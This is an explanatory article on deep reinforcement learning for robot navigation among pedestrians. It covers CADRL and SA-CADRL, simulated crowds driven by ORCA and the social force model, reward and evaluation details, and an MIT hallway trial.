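# Deep reinforcement learning for robot navigation in crowds, trained against simulated pedestrians

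## How a robot learns to cross a crowd in simulation

Deep reinforcement learning for crowd navigation is a family of methods for steering mobile robots among walking people. A neural network learns the rule for avoiding people by trial and error, instead of an engineer writing it by hand. A simulated robot crosses a simulated crowd thousands or millions of times, receiving a numerical reward when it reaches its goal and a penalty when it hits someone. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that later crossings score higher. The finished rule, or policy, maps what the robot observes to its next velocity, and engineers can then run it on a delivery vehicle or a service robot.

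Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, trace the field back to RHINO and MINERVA, which guided museum visitors in Germany and the United States in the late 1990s. Many later controllers reacted to nearby people by a fixed rule, which is quick to compute but doesn't look ahead. Others predicted everyone's path and planned around the predictions. If the predicted paths cover all the free space, the robot stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed working out the interaction during training, so that the robot would have some foresight without computing everyone's path as it drives. One difficulty with this approach is that the simulated people are also programs, and the policy comes to fit their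 behavior.

### The task

A robot and a pedestrian are heading for their goals along straight paths that cross, and neither can tell the other where it is going. Chen and colleagues describe each of them by nine numbers. A sensor can measure five: two coordinates of position, two of velocity, and a radius, since the model treats every body as a disc. The other four are hidden: two coordinates of the goal, the preferred speed and the heading angle. Heading is among them because, as Everett, Chen and How (2021) point out in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a flat laser scanner makes it easy to estimate where people are and how fast they move, but much harder to estimate which way their bodies face. The robot therefore bases its decisions on fourteen numbers, its own nine and the pedestrian's observable five.

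In symbols, the robot needs a policy π that makes the expected time to its goal, E[t_g], as small as possible while

‖p_t − p̃_t‖ ≥ r + r̃ at every time t,

where p and p̃ are the positions of robot and pedestrian, and r and r̃ their radii. The time is an expected one because the robot knows neither the pedestrian's goal nor the rule by which the pedestrian avoids others. Each further person adds a constraint of the same form. Finding the exact optimum is hard, and practical methods get around this by assuming something about the pedestrian's rule. A common assumption is reciprocity: the pedestrian follows the same avoidance rule as the robot and takes a share of the avoiding. The main uncertainty left is then where the pedestrian wants to go.

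### Rewards, values and policies

Reinforcement learning treats the crossing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The state is the current configuration, here the fourteen numbers. The action is the velocity the robot picks for the next time step. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. The robot's next position follows from its velocity, but the pedestrian's next step depends on a hidden goal and rule, so the robot does not know the transition model. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a simplification for pedestrians, because the last few seconds of a person's walk also carry hints about the goal.

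A typical reward, the one behind the 2016 system CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), gives 1 for arrival and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for passing within 0.2 m. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the robot can expect from there on:

V(s₀) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

An invented example shows how values determine the robot's behaviour. Let γ be 0.97 per step, the setting that Everett and colleagues used. Suppose the robot can cross in front of the pedestrian and arrive after 10 steps, or slow down, pass behind and arrive after 12. Passing behind is worth 0.97¹², or about 0.69. Crossing in front is worth 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, if there is no collision, but a collision at the fifth step would end the run with −0.25 × 0.97⁵, or about −0.21. Crossing in front is therefore the better choice only if the chance of a collision is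 below roughly 4.6 per cent. That chance depends on how readily the pedestrian makes room, which in training is determined by the program that moves the pedestrians.

Value-based methods train a network to estimate the state value V. The robot then picks the candidate velocity with the best combination of immediate reward and next-state value, so it has to predict where the pedestrian will be a moment later. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, and the network outputs an action directly. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), both common in crowd navigation, also train a value estimate, the "critic", to steady the updates. The robot does not need the critic after training.

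### Two ways to move a simulated pedestrian

Most simulated crowds in this literature move according to one of two older rules. CrowdNav, which Kabir and Mysorewala identify as the field's most popular simulation environment, lets researchers choose between them.

In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a simulated pedestrian starts each time step with a preferred velocity, which points at the goal. For each neighbour, the program finds the set of relative velocities, called the velocity obstacle, that would lead to a collision within a chosen time horizon if both walkers kept their course. If their current relative velocity is in this set, the program finds the smallest change that would bring it out and makes each walker responsible for half. The program rules out some velocities for each neighbour, and the pedestrian takes the remaining velocity closest to the preferred one.

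ORCA has each walker make half of the correction because two walkers who both react in full can overcorrect and start to oscillate. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier rule, reciprocal velocity obstacles, dealt with this by assuming equal responsibility. A walker following ORCA therefore relies on the other person to make the rest of the correction. If that person walks straight on, the two are still on course to collide. The walker may make up the shortfall in later time steps, but with less room.

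ORCA also has faults that affect any robot trained against it. It plans one step ahead and treats the neighbours' velocities as constant. Chen and colleagues show a two-agent case in which one ORCA agent forces the other to take a wide arc to its goal. Everett and colleagues enlarged the radii in the calculation by 5 per cent to offset numerical errors, because more than half of their runs with ten ORCA agents otherwise included a collision. However, more agents got stuck when the radii were enlarged.

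The other rule is the social force model. Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* bases it on the idea that people walk as if forces acted on them. These forces represent motives, not physical pushes. The program calculates a pedestrian's acceleration as follows.

1. It subtracts the actual velocity from the desired one and divides by a relaxation time of 0.5 s. Someone who is standing still and wants to walk at 1.34 m/s, the mean desired speed in the original simulations, accelerates towards the goal at about 2.7 m/s².
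2. It adds a repulsion from every other person, which falls off exponentially with distance. With the published parameters, a person who stands still repels a walker by about 0.13 m/s² when their centres are 1.2 m apart and by about 0.95 m/s² at 0.6 m. Around a moving person the zone of repulsion stretches into an ellipse along the direction of walking, because others leave space for the next step.
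3. It gives people outside a 200-degree field of view only half their normal weight.
4. It adds a repulsion from walls, which rises more steeply at close range, sums all the terms, updates the velocity and caps the speed at 1.3 times the desired speed.

The full model can also include attractions, such as friends or shop windows, and random fluctuations, but Helbing and Molnár left both out of their simulations. The simulated walkers still formed lanes when heading in opposite directions, and two groups at a narrow door took turns to pass. Both patterns occur in real crowds. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the flow of a crowd, but weaker evidence that it reproduces how a person behaves when close to another person, let alone to a robot.

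In Helbing and Molnár's model, two pedestrians give way to each other because the program applies the same equation to both. Helbing and Molnár do not mention reciprocity, and their pedestrians do not calculate how much of the avoiding others will do. The shares can be unequal, as when one person comes up behind another and the person behind reacts at full weight while the person in front reacts at half. The equation also does not depend on both people reacting. If one ignores the other, the repulsion on the one who does react grows as the gap closes.

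### Why the training takes place in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Everett and colleagues trained their policy for about two million episodes, in each of which a group of agents tried to get from start to goal. This took about 24 hours with 32 simulations running in parallel. With real people and ten-second episodes, the same training would take more than 230 days without a break.

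People would also probably not volunteer to walk in front of a robot early in its training, when it navigates badly and often acts at random. Agents with an untrained network wander at random and almost never collect a positive reward, so Everett and colleagues first had the network imitate an existing solution. The agents then reached their goals reliably when nobody was in the way, but they were still poor at avoiding collisions. Learning also requires deliberate experiments, so Chen and colleagues made their agents take a random action half of the time at the start of reinforcement learning, and later one time in ten.

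Simulation also reduces the need for recorded data. A robot that learns by imitation needs recordings of people or expert drivers, whereas in self-play, where the other agents run the same policy as the learner, the agents generate their own experience. However, nothing in this process checks that experience against real pedestrians. Kabir and Mysorewala name the lack of realistic behaviour as CrowdNav's main limitation. Ten years after CADRL, Shen and colleagues still put the gap between simulation and reality first among the open problems of learned planners. They list unmodelled behaviour by other agents among its causes, along with sensor noise and imperfect actuation.

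### Visible and invisible robots

A researcher who simulates pedestrians with ORCA or the social force model has to decide whether they react to the robot. If the robot is visible, the program includes it among each pedestrian's neighbours. An ORCA pedestrian then makes half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision with the robot, and a social force pedestrian is repelled by the robot as it would be by another pedestrian. If the robot is invisible, the program leaves it out of these calculations, so the pedestrians avoid only one another and the robot has to do all of the work of avoiding them.

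In the crossing example above, a visible robot that cuts in front of the pedestrian runs a small risk of collision, because the pedestrian also tries to avoid it. The risk is much larger for an invisible robot, so the same reward can favour different policies in the two settings.

### How researchers score a policy

Researchers compare policies by running them on the same set of random test cases. Everett and colleagues used 500 for each crowd size. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit and without a collision. The collision rate is the share in which it hits someone, and the timeout rate is the share in which it runs out of time, often because it is stuck. A design change can reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other, as the 5 per cent margin in ORCA did, so a low collision rate is hard to interpret without the timeout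 rate.

Speed calls for a measure that does not depend on how far away the goal was. Extra time to goal is the travel time minus the time that a straight path at preferred speed would take:

t_e = t_g − d / v_pref

A robot with 8 m to cover and a preferred speed of 1 m/s needs at least 8 s. If it arrives after 9.5 s, its extra time is 1.5 s. Everett and colleagues average extra time over successful runs only, which is reasonable because a robot that crashes never arrives. But a policy that fails in the difficult cases can have a misleadingly low average, because only the easy cases are counted.

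Speed and success do not show how the robot treated the people it passed, so researchers also record the time it spent too close to them, with the gap to the nearest person below a comfort distance, often 0.2 m from edge to edge. Some also record how often the robot enters a person's upcoming path, and how near the person is at that moment. In the papers that Kabir and Mysorewala surveyed, 65 per cent reported a success rate and 57 per cent a collision rate, but only 30 per cent reported separation distance, 27 per cent a measure of comfort or intrusion, and 11.7 per cent a timeout rate. Two policies with the same success rate may therefore differ a good deal in how closely they pass people, and the published results often do not show the difference.

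## CADRL: a value network learned by two agents avoiding each other

CADRL is a value-based method whose network rates configurations of two agents. At every sensor update, a short search uses these ratings to pick a velocity. Chen and colleagues trained the network by self-play between two simulated agents. They use "agent" for both robots and pedestrians because their simulation does not distinguish between them.

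### What goes into the network

The joint state has fourteen numbers, nine for the robot and five for the other agent. Chen and colleagues convert each joint state to a frame with the robot at the origin and the x-axis pointing at its goal. In map coordinates, the same encounter would produce different numbers at the two ends of a corridor, and the network would have to learn it twice. Suppose the robot is at (2, 1), its goal at (2, 9) and a pedestrian at (5, 4). In the new frame, the goal is 8 m straight ahead and the pedestrian is at (3, −3), which means 3 m ahead and 3 m to the right.

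The conversion leaves eleven numbers, because it removes the robot's own position and replaces the two coordinates of the goal with a single distance. Chen and colleagues add four more that can be calculated from these, probably to make learning easier: the distance between the agents, the sum of their radii, and the sine and cosine of the robot's heading. These fifteen inputs feed three hidden layers of 150, 100 and 100 units. The network has about 28,000 weights, and they kept it this small for speed. A network with twice as many units in each layer produced similar paths but took twice as long. With one other agent nearby, the smaller network took 5.7 ms per decision on a desktop processor.

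### The reward, and a sign that cannot be right

CADRL's reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a graded penalty for gaps below 0.2 m. The penalty depends on d, the smallest gap between the agents' edges during the next time step, assuming the robot moves at the velocity being considered and the other agent keeps its current velocity.

Chen and colleagues print the graded penalty as −0.1 − d/2, where d is the gap between the agents, but the minus sign before d/2 is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, the penalty is −0.1 when the agents are just touching, −0.15 at a gap of 0.1 m, and almost −0.2 just before it vanishes at 0.2 m. A robot that was already too close could therefore improve its score by moving closer still, as long as it did not collide. Everett and colleagues later printed −0.1 + d/2, and so did Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*,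 a paper from a laboratory in Lausanne whose first author is a different Chen. With the plus sign, the penalty is −0.05 at 0.1 m and shrinks steadily to zero at 0.2 m, which rewards the robot for backing off.

The 2016 results cannot show which formula the program used, because an agent avoids the penalty under either one by staying 0.2 m away, and the trained agents settled at about that distance. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) gives a third version, −0.1 + 0.05d. Its value is −0.095 at 0.1 m and hardly changes between contact and the 0.2 m limit.

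Chen and colleagues also adjust the discounting for the agent's preferred speed, v_pref. They multiply a reward at time t by γ to the power t·v_pref instead of γ to the power t. An agent with a clear path of length d_g needs d_g/v_pref seconds to reach its goal, so its value is γ to the power d_g, whatever its preferred speed. With γ at 0.97, such an agent 6 m from its goal has a value of about 0.83. Without the adjustment, the value would be 0.89 for an agent that walks at 1.5 m/s and 0.69 for one that walks at 0.5 m/s, and the values of slow agents could become very small.

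### Choosing a velocity by looking one second ahead

To pick the best velocity exactly, the robot would have to average over everything the other agent might do next. Chen and colleagues instead use a single guess about what the other agent will do.

1. The program averages the other agent's measured velocity over the past 0.5 s. This smoothing helps against oscillation.
2. It moves the other agent forward by 1 s at that average velocity.
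3. It draws up 35 candidate velocities for the robot. Of these, 25 follow a fixed pattern, which includes heading for the goal and keeping the current heading, and 10 are random.
4. For each candidate it works out where the robot would be after 1 s, the reward for that second, and the network's value for the resulting configuration.
5. It chooses the candidate with the highest sum of reward and discounted value.

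In this example, a robot has a preferred speed of 1 m/s and a goal 6 m straight ahead. A pedestrian is 1.7 m ahead and 1 m to the left, walking to the right at 1 m/s. Both have a radius of 0.3 m. After 1 s at constant velocity, the pedestrian will be on the robot's path, 1.7 m from the robot's current position. The table compares three of the 35 candidates, using γ = 0.97 and the plus sign in the penalty. The gaps follow from the geometry, but the network values are invented.

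| Candidate | Smallest gap | Reward | Value after 1 s | Reward + 0.97 × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at full speed | 0.10 m | −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Straight on at half speed | 0.60 m | 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 30 degrees to the left at full speed | 0.37 m | 0 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The robot turns left and passes behind the pedestrian. It can change velocity before the second is up, because it repeats the search at the next sensor update. It assumes that the pedestrian's velocity stays constant for that one second only. The network's value accounts for what the pedestrian may do afterwards, because it was learned from encounters in which the other agent did react.

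A real robot cannot immediately move in any direction, but the search can easily account for this by leaving out velocities the robot cannot reach. Chen and colleagues tried a version of the agent that had a limited turning rate and could only travel within 30 degrees of its current heading. In one test configuration, the unrestricted agent passed behind the other agent, while the restricted one slowed down.

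### Training: ORCA first, then self-play

Chen and colleagues began with 500 trajectories of agents steered by ORCA, which yielded about 20,000 configurations. They labelled each configuration with the value corresponding to the time the agent then took to reach its goal, and fitted the network to these labels in just under ten minutes. The network learned to estimate how long a trip takes from a given configuration rather than to copy ORCA's choices, so the search could use its estimates to find velocities that ORCA would not have picked. Even at this stage, some of the resulting paths were shorter than ORCA's. They were also too cautious, with gaps of more than 0.4 m, although the reward penalises only gaps below 0.2 m.

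Self-play then refined the estimates. In each episode, two agents navigated past each other in a few random encounters, both using the current network and sometimes trying a random velocity. The program calculated new values for the configurations they had passed through, using an older copy of the network that it replaced at intervals. It added these examples to a large store, replacing older ones, and trained the network on random samples from it. Chen and colleagues also lowered the value by 0.1 when one agent had arrived quickly while the other was badly delayed.

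The values of the test encounters settled after about 800 episodes, and by then the gap in one of them had shrunk from 0.4 m to 0.2 m. In the case where one ORCA agent forces the other into a wide arc, the agent that had pushed ahead now slowed down and passed behind. Training took less than three hours. GA3C-CADRL, the group's later system, needed two million episodes. Everett and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that CADRL only had to improve a policy that was already decent.

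Chen and colleagues repeated the training with three different sets of ORCA trajectories, and times to goal differed by less than 5 per cent. However, *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the side on which two agents pass each other depends largely on the initial network and the random encounters.

In self-play, the other agent's behavior changes whenever the network changes, so the final values estimate what happens when the other agent also runs CADRL. If the network gives a configuration a value of 0.85, that value partly depends on the other agent making room as CADRL would.

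### More than two agents

The network has inputs for only one other agent. For a larger group, Chen and colleagues apply it to each neighbour separately and use a worst-case rule. Every candidate velocity gets one score per neighbour, the lowest of these becomes its overall score, and the robot takes the candidate whose lowest score is highest:

choose the velocity a that maximises min over i of [ R_i(a) + γ^(Δt·v_pref) · V_i(a) ]

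where i runs over the neighbours and Δt is the 1 s step. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. With ten agents, a decision took 62 ms.

The rule produced some orderly group behaviour. When six agents on a circle had to reach the opposite side, each swerved more than it would have for one other agent, which left room in the middle for all of them. When three pairs of agents, side by side, had to swap places, the middle pair slowed down and let the outer agents through. Chen and colleagues still call the rule an approximation to a network trained with the whole group present.

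Choosing the action with the highest minimum score can go wrong. In an invented example, a robot has a near neighbour A and a more distant neighbour B. Slowing down scores 0.60 against A and 0.85 against B, while turning left scores 0.62 against A and 0.65 against B. The robot turns left because the lowest score for that action is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for slowing down. It gains 0.02 against A but loses 0.20 against B, because B's score has no effect when A's is lower.

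In 2017, Chen and colleagues found that CADRL agents in four-agent runs sometimes came within 0.1 m of each other. They blamed the dominance of the closest neighbour, which could lead an agent to dodge one neighbour and head for another. The Lausanne group rebuilt CADRL for their 2018 comparison and tested it among simulated pedestrians who ignored the robot. It collided in 22 per cent of 500 cases, while their own network, which processes all the pedestrians together, had no collisions. The Lausanne group attribute CADRL's failures to the worst-case rule. The comparison supports this explanation, since they kept the part of the network that estimates the final value the same in both systems.

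### How CADRL compared with ORCA

The 2016 experiments took place entirely in simulation. In the first, two identical agents approached a common point at different angles. At angles from 90 to 150 degrees, CADRL agents lost much less time than ORCA agents. At angles near zero, they were slightly slower because they kept the 0.2 m gap.

For a broader test, Chen and colleagues placed two, four, six or eight agents in a square with sides of 4 to 7 m. They drew preferred speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s and radii between 0.3 and 0.5 m, and ran 100 random cases for each group size. The table gives the extra time to goal in seconds, including the 90th percentile.

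| Agents | ORCA, average | CADRL, average | ORCA, 90th percentile | CADRL, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 1.01 |

CADRL and ORCA performed similarly in typical cases, and most of CADRL's advantage came from hard ones, such as those where ORCA sent agents on long detours. The improvement of more than 26 per cent claimed in the abstract appears to be the smallest gain at the 75th percentile, which occurred with two agents. At the 90th percentile, the gain with two agents was 23 per cent. The version with limited turning was a little slower than the unrestricted one, at 0.31 s for two agents and 0.59 s for eight, but still much faster than ORCA.

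CADRL saved time while generally keeping larger gaps between agents than ORCA did. With two agents, the smallest gap averaged 0.199 m for CADRL and 0.122 m for ORCA. With eight, the averages were 0.171 m and 0.110 m. The exception is the six-agent setting, where the paper gives 0.117 m for CADRL. That figure may be another misprint, since the limited-turning version averaged 0.180 m there.

When the same group repeated the comparison in 2017 on 200 random cases, CADRL's average extra time was 0.25 s with two agents and 0.41 s with four, against 0.46 s and 0.86 s for ORCA. The result therefore holds up on a second set of cases. However, ORCA's performance depends on its settings, and Everett and colleagues found that ORCA's time horizon changes its paths considerably. The 2016 comparison also does not include collision or timeout rates.

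The larger limitation is that in each of these runs, either all agents followed CADRL or all followed ORCA. A CADRL agent therefore only met others that chose their velocities with the same search and network. The averages show how well a fleet of CADRL robots would coordinate, but not how a single one would fare among people, or even among ORCA agents.

Chen and colleagues also showed a CADRL agent steering around a series of stationary obstacles, which the program represented as agents with zero velocity. Chen and colleagues warned that it could get stuck among densely packed obstacles, because CADRL avoids collisions but does not plan routes. In a second example, the agent met another agent that walked straight ahead and never reacted, and it swerved further to the left than it did for a cooperative partner. These examples are encouraging, but each is a single run, so we can't tell from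 them how often the policy would fail.

### When the one-second guess overrules the network

CADRL's search makes inconsistent assumptions about how the other agent moves. The network's values come from encounters in which that agent reacts, but the penalty for coming too close is based on a geometric check in which the agent keeps its velocity for a full second.

Everett and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two agents on crossing paths. The trained network correctly gave the highest value to a velocity that would take the first agent around one side of the second. But the geometric check penalised this velocity because it pointed towards where the second agent would be if it did not react. Driving straight on therefore had the highest combined score. The agents avoided a collision, but this choice was inefficient for both, and a cooperative second agent would probably have moved out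 of the way if the first had chosen the better velocity.

The penalty can easily outweigh differences in the network's output, because neighbouring configurations have similar values. In the worked example above, the three values differ by only 0.01, while the penalty for going straight on is 0.05, which at those values is worth about two seconds of travel. A predicted near miss can therefore rule out a velocity that the network rates as clearly faster, even if the near miss would never have happened.

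A shorter prediction would reduce the error, but Everett and colleagues explain that if the step is too short, the 35 candidates lead to almost the same configuration, and the differences between their values become smaller than the network's inaccuracy. In their experiments, training failed to converge when the step was too short or too long. They chose 1 s by trial and had little theoretical reason for it.

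The severity of the conflict depends on how the other agent moves. If a pedestrian walks straight on, the check is right and the network's estimate is too optimistic, so the check gives some protection against people who do not cooperate. Everett and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable with few agents, but constant velocity becomes a worse guess in larger groups, where everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else. The Lausanne group replaced this guess during training with the true next configuration from the simulator, but a robot on the street has no simulator and still needs some prediction. Everett and colleagues removed the prediction step by training a network to output the action directly.

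## SA-CADRL: penalising the wrong passing side

CADRL's reward does not depend on which side the robot passes people on, although most people habitually pass on one side. In 2017, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for being on the wrong side and called the result SA-CADRL, for socially aware CADRL. They trained one version to follow right-handed rules and another to follow left-handed rules, and tested the right-handed version on a vehicle in a busy university building.

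### Passing habits that nobody programmed

Two people who meet head-on can pass equally well by both keeping right or both keeping left. In self-play, both agents run the same network, so training can settle on a side without any instruction.

Chen and colleagues found that when two identical plain CADRL agents swapped places, they passed on the right, each moving to its own right. They still did so when the starting positions were slightly offset, and changed sides only at a larger offset, where the other side gave shorter and smoother paths. This resembles a human habit, but two agents with different sizes and preferred speeds passed on the left. The network's inputs include size and speed as well as position, so its way of breaking a tie need not depend on position alone, as the human rule does.

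The habits were also inconsistent with each other. Under the right-handed rules common in North America, people pass on the right and overtake on the left. A version of SA-CADRL trained without the side penalty passed on the right in 90 per cent of two-agent cases, but it usually overtook on the right too.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that human norms arise in a similar way, as a by-product of people avoiding each other efficiently and expecting others to do their share. Their simulations show that a convention can emerge this way, but that it need not be the human one. Any convention works in self-play because the partner shares it, but a pedestrian may not.

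A later test suggests that such habits are common. In *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) retrained CADRL, GA3C-CADRL and a graph-based policy called RGL among ORCA pedestrians, then recorded which side each policy chose when it met a single pedestrian. The table shows how often each policy took the side it favoured.

| Policy | Passing | Overtaking | Crossing |
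|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 95% | 62% | 60% |
| GA3C-CADRL | 97% | 64% | 94% |
| RGL | 61% | 70% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues say that CADRL and GA3C-CADRL consistently prefer one passing side because of a reward term for side norms. This explanation can't be right, because they also state that all their models shared one reward function, and the reward published for CADRL in 2016 has no such term. RGL was also more consistent than CADRL in two of the three situations. Each policy more likely developed its own side preference in training.

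### Three regions that count as breaches

Earlier researchers tried to produce human-like motion by recording people, or robots under human control, and looking for a reward that would reproduce features of the recorded paths, such as the smallest distance to others. Chen and colleagues object that these features vary from person to person, and even between one person's runs. It is hard to specify when someone should start to swerve and by how much, but easy to recognise when they are on the wrong side. The SA-CADRL reward therefore defines only what counts as a breach of the passing rules, and the robot learns in training how to move without committing one.

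The total reward is CADRL's reward plus a norm penalty. The norm penalty has a fixed size, q_n, and applies whenever the configuration of the robot and its closest neighbour falls in one of three regions. For right-handed rules, with distances in metres, these are:

- **Passing:** d_g > 3, 1 < x̃ < 4, −2 < ỹ < 0 and |φ̃ − ψ| > 3π/4.
- **Overtaking:** 0 < x̃ < 3, 0 < ỹ < 1, |v| > |ṽ| and |φ̃ − ψ| < π/4.
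- **Crossing:** d_g > 3, d̃ < 2, φ̃_rot > 0 and −3π/4 < φ̃ − ψ < −π/4.

Here d_g is the robot's distance to its goal, and (x̃, ỹ) is the other agent's position in a frame with the robot at the origin and the goal straight ahead. A negative ỹ means the other agent is on the right. The speeds of the robot and the other agent are |v| and |ṽ|, their headings are ψ and φ̃, and d̃ is the distance between them.

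The passing region contains oncoming agents on the robot's right, where they would be if the robot were keeping left. The overtaking region contains slower agents on the robot's left going the same way. The crossing region contains nearby agents coming from the left at roughly a right angle. The angle φ̃_rot, calculated from the difference between the robot's and the agent's velocities, distinguishes cases where the robot crosses first from those where the agent does.

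Suppose the robot is facing its goal 6 m away, and an oncoming agent is at (2.5, −1). All four passing conditions hold: the goal is more than 3 m away, 2.5 lies between 1 and 4, −1 lies between −2 and 0, and the headings differ by 180 degrees, more than the required 135. The robot therefore receives the penalty. If each agent moves a little over half a metre to its own right, ỹ becomes positive and the penalty stops. An oncoming agent at (2.5, 1) would not have triggered it.

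The region also includes harmless encounters. If the oncoming agent is at (2.5, −1.9) and both have a radius of 0.3 m, they will pass with a gap of 1.3 m if neither changes course. The robot still receives the penalty, and moving to the correct side would take it across the other agent's path.

### Why rough boundaries are good enough

Passing on the left and passing on the right are about equally fast in a symmetrical encounter, so the network gives them similar values, and a small penalty on one is enough to make the other the better choice. A robot that passes on the correct side stays out of the penalised region regardless of exactly where its edge lies. This is why Chen and colleagues found that the size of the regions had little effect on the final policy, provided that training converged.

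When the penalised side is faster, the robot weighs the penalty against the detour needed to avoid it. With CADRL's discount factor of 0.97, each extra metre of travel reduces the value by about 3 per cent. If the value is 0.80 and the penalties for one encounter add up to 0.03 (both figures are invented), the robot will accept a detour of up to about 1.25 m to keep to the rule. A larger q_n would make it accept longer detours.

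The size of the regions affects how long training takes. With the regions given above, the policy passed, crossed and overtook correctly on all the validation cases after 700 episodes. With regions 30 per cent smaller, this took 1,250 episodes, probably because agents in random encounters enter a smaller region less often and for less time, so fewer training examples contain information about the rule. Even the full-size passing region is only 3 m long, and two agents approaching each other at 1.2 m/s each cover that distance in 1.25 s. Regions larger than the original could make training unstable.

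Random exploration is slow to discover passes on the other side, because a run can last a few hundred steps and an occasional random velocity rarely changes the side on which agents pass. Chen and colleagues therefore mirrored some of the runs in the robot-to-goal axis, which turns every pass on the left into one on the right. A mirrored run is just as feasible as the original, but the program recalculates its values because the norm penalty applies at different moments. This gives the network examples of both sides to train on, even if the agents have only tried one. Without mirroring, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

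The training program also keeps runs that ended in a collision in a separate store and draws examples from both stores. Otherwise, only a small part of the examples would have been hard, because at least 90 per cent of the random encounters were easy, with the agent travelling mostly straight to its goal.

Chen and colleagues trained a left-handed and a right-handed policy from the same initial network, and each learned the passing rule it was trained for. Repeated training runs gave similar policies. The penalty therefore let the designers choose the passing side, which had been largely a matter of chance with plain CADRL.

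### A network with room for four agents

The network in SA-CADRL takes in the robot and three neighbours together, whereas CADRL rates one neighbour at a time. SA-CADRL's network has thirty inputs, six for the robot and eight for each neighbour.

The order in which the program lists the neighbours should not matter. In an ordinary network it would, because each input has its own weights, so the network would have to learn the same encounter separately for every order. Chen and colleagues prevent this by using the same weights for all three neighbours in the first two layers. A max-pooling layer then takes the largest value of each feature across the agents, which stays the same if two neighbours are swapped. Two further layers turn these maxima into a single value for the whole configuration.

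If there are fewer than three neighbours, the program fills the empty places with copies of the closest one and flags the copies as virtual. One network can therefore handle two, three or four agents. Choosing a velocity took 8.7 ms on a desktop processor. Training took about nine hours for 3,000 episodes, compared with about two hours for 1,000 episodes with two agents.

The four-agent network also kept agents further apart. In four-agent runs, the tenth percentile of the smallest gap was about 0.16 m for all three SA-CADRL policies and just under 0.10 m for CADRL. The policy without a norm penalty did as well as the other two, so the improvement came from the network and its training with four agents, not from keeping to one side.

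### How well the policies kept to the rule

Chen and colleagues tested SA-CADRL on the same 200 random cases as CADRL and ORCA. They mirrored each case so that the set favoured neither side, and ORCA, as expected, split almost evenly between the two. A run counts as a breach if it stays in the left-handed or right-handed version of a penalty region for more than half a second. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of runs that followed the right-handed rule.

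| Agents | Policy | Average extra time | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CADRL | 0.25 s | 63 | 62 | 57 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, no norm penalty | 0.27 s | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 0.30 s | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 0.31 s | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| 4 | CADRL | 0.41 s | 69 | 59 | 54 |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, no norm penalty | 0.44 s | 67 | 67 | 38 |
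| 4 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 0.49 s | 17 | 33 | 27 |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 0.46 s | 88 | 71 | 70 |

The fairest comparison is between SA-CADRL with and without the penalty, since the network is the same. With two agents, the policy already passed correctly 90 per cent of the time without the penalty, and the right-handed penalty raised this to 98 per cent. It raised correct overtaking from 37 to 83 per cent. With the left-handed penalty, the policy almost always passed on the opposite side.

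With four agents, the right-handed policy followed the rule in 88 per cent of passing cases, 71 per cent of crossing cases and 70 per cent of overtaking cases. One probable reason for the drop is that the correct side for passing one neighbour is often the wrong side for another, and the penalty depends only on the closest one.

Chen and colleagues say that following the norms increases extra time by about 20 per cent. This roughly matches the increase over plain CADRL, which ranges from 12 to 24 per cent. Compared with the same network without the penalty, the increase is 5 to 15 per cent, or between 0.02 and 0.05 s per trip. Either increase is small, and both SA-CADRL policies were still much faster than ORCA.

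These percentages come from a test that uses the same regions as the reward. They show that training reduced what it was meant to reduce, but not whether an onlooker would agree that the robot kept right. As in 2016, the agents in a run apparently all followed the same policy.

### Ten trips through a university building

For the physical trial, Chen and colleagues used a small vehicle with a laser scanner, depth sensors and four webcams. A separate planner handled walls and other fixed obstacles and set an intermediate goal up to 5 m ahead. Ten times a second, SA-CADRL chose a velocity towards that goal from the directions that were free. The vehicle added a buffer to each pedestrian's size for comfort.

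The vehicle drove to ten random goals, more than 50 m apart on average, at a nominal 1.2 m/s, about average walking pace. Each minute, an average of 10.2 people came within 2 m of it. These were ordinary passers-by, such as tourists and students between lectures. A safety driver walked about 5 m behind and never had to intervene. The ten drives add up to more than 500 m, which takes about seven minutes at that speed, so the vehicle must have come close to at least 70 people. MIT News' *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* reports that the tests took place in MIT's Stata Center and that the vehicle drove for 20 minutes at a time without a collision.

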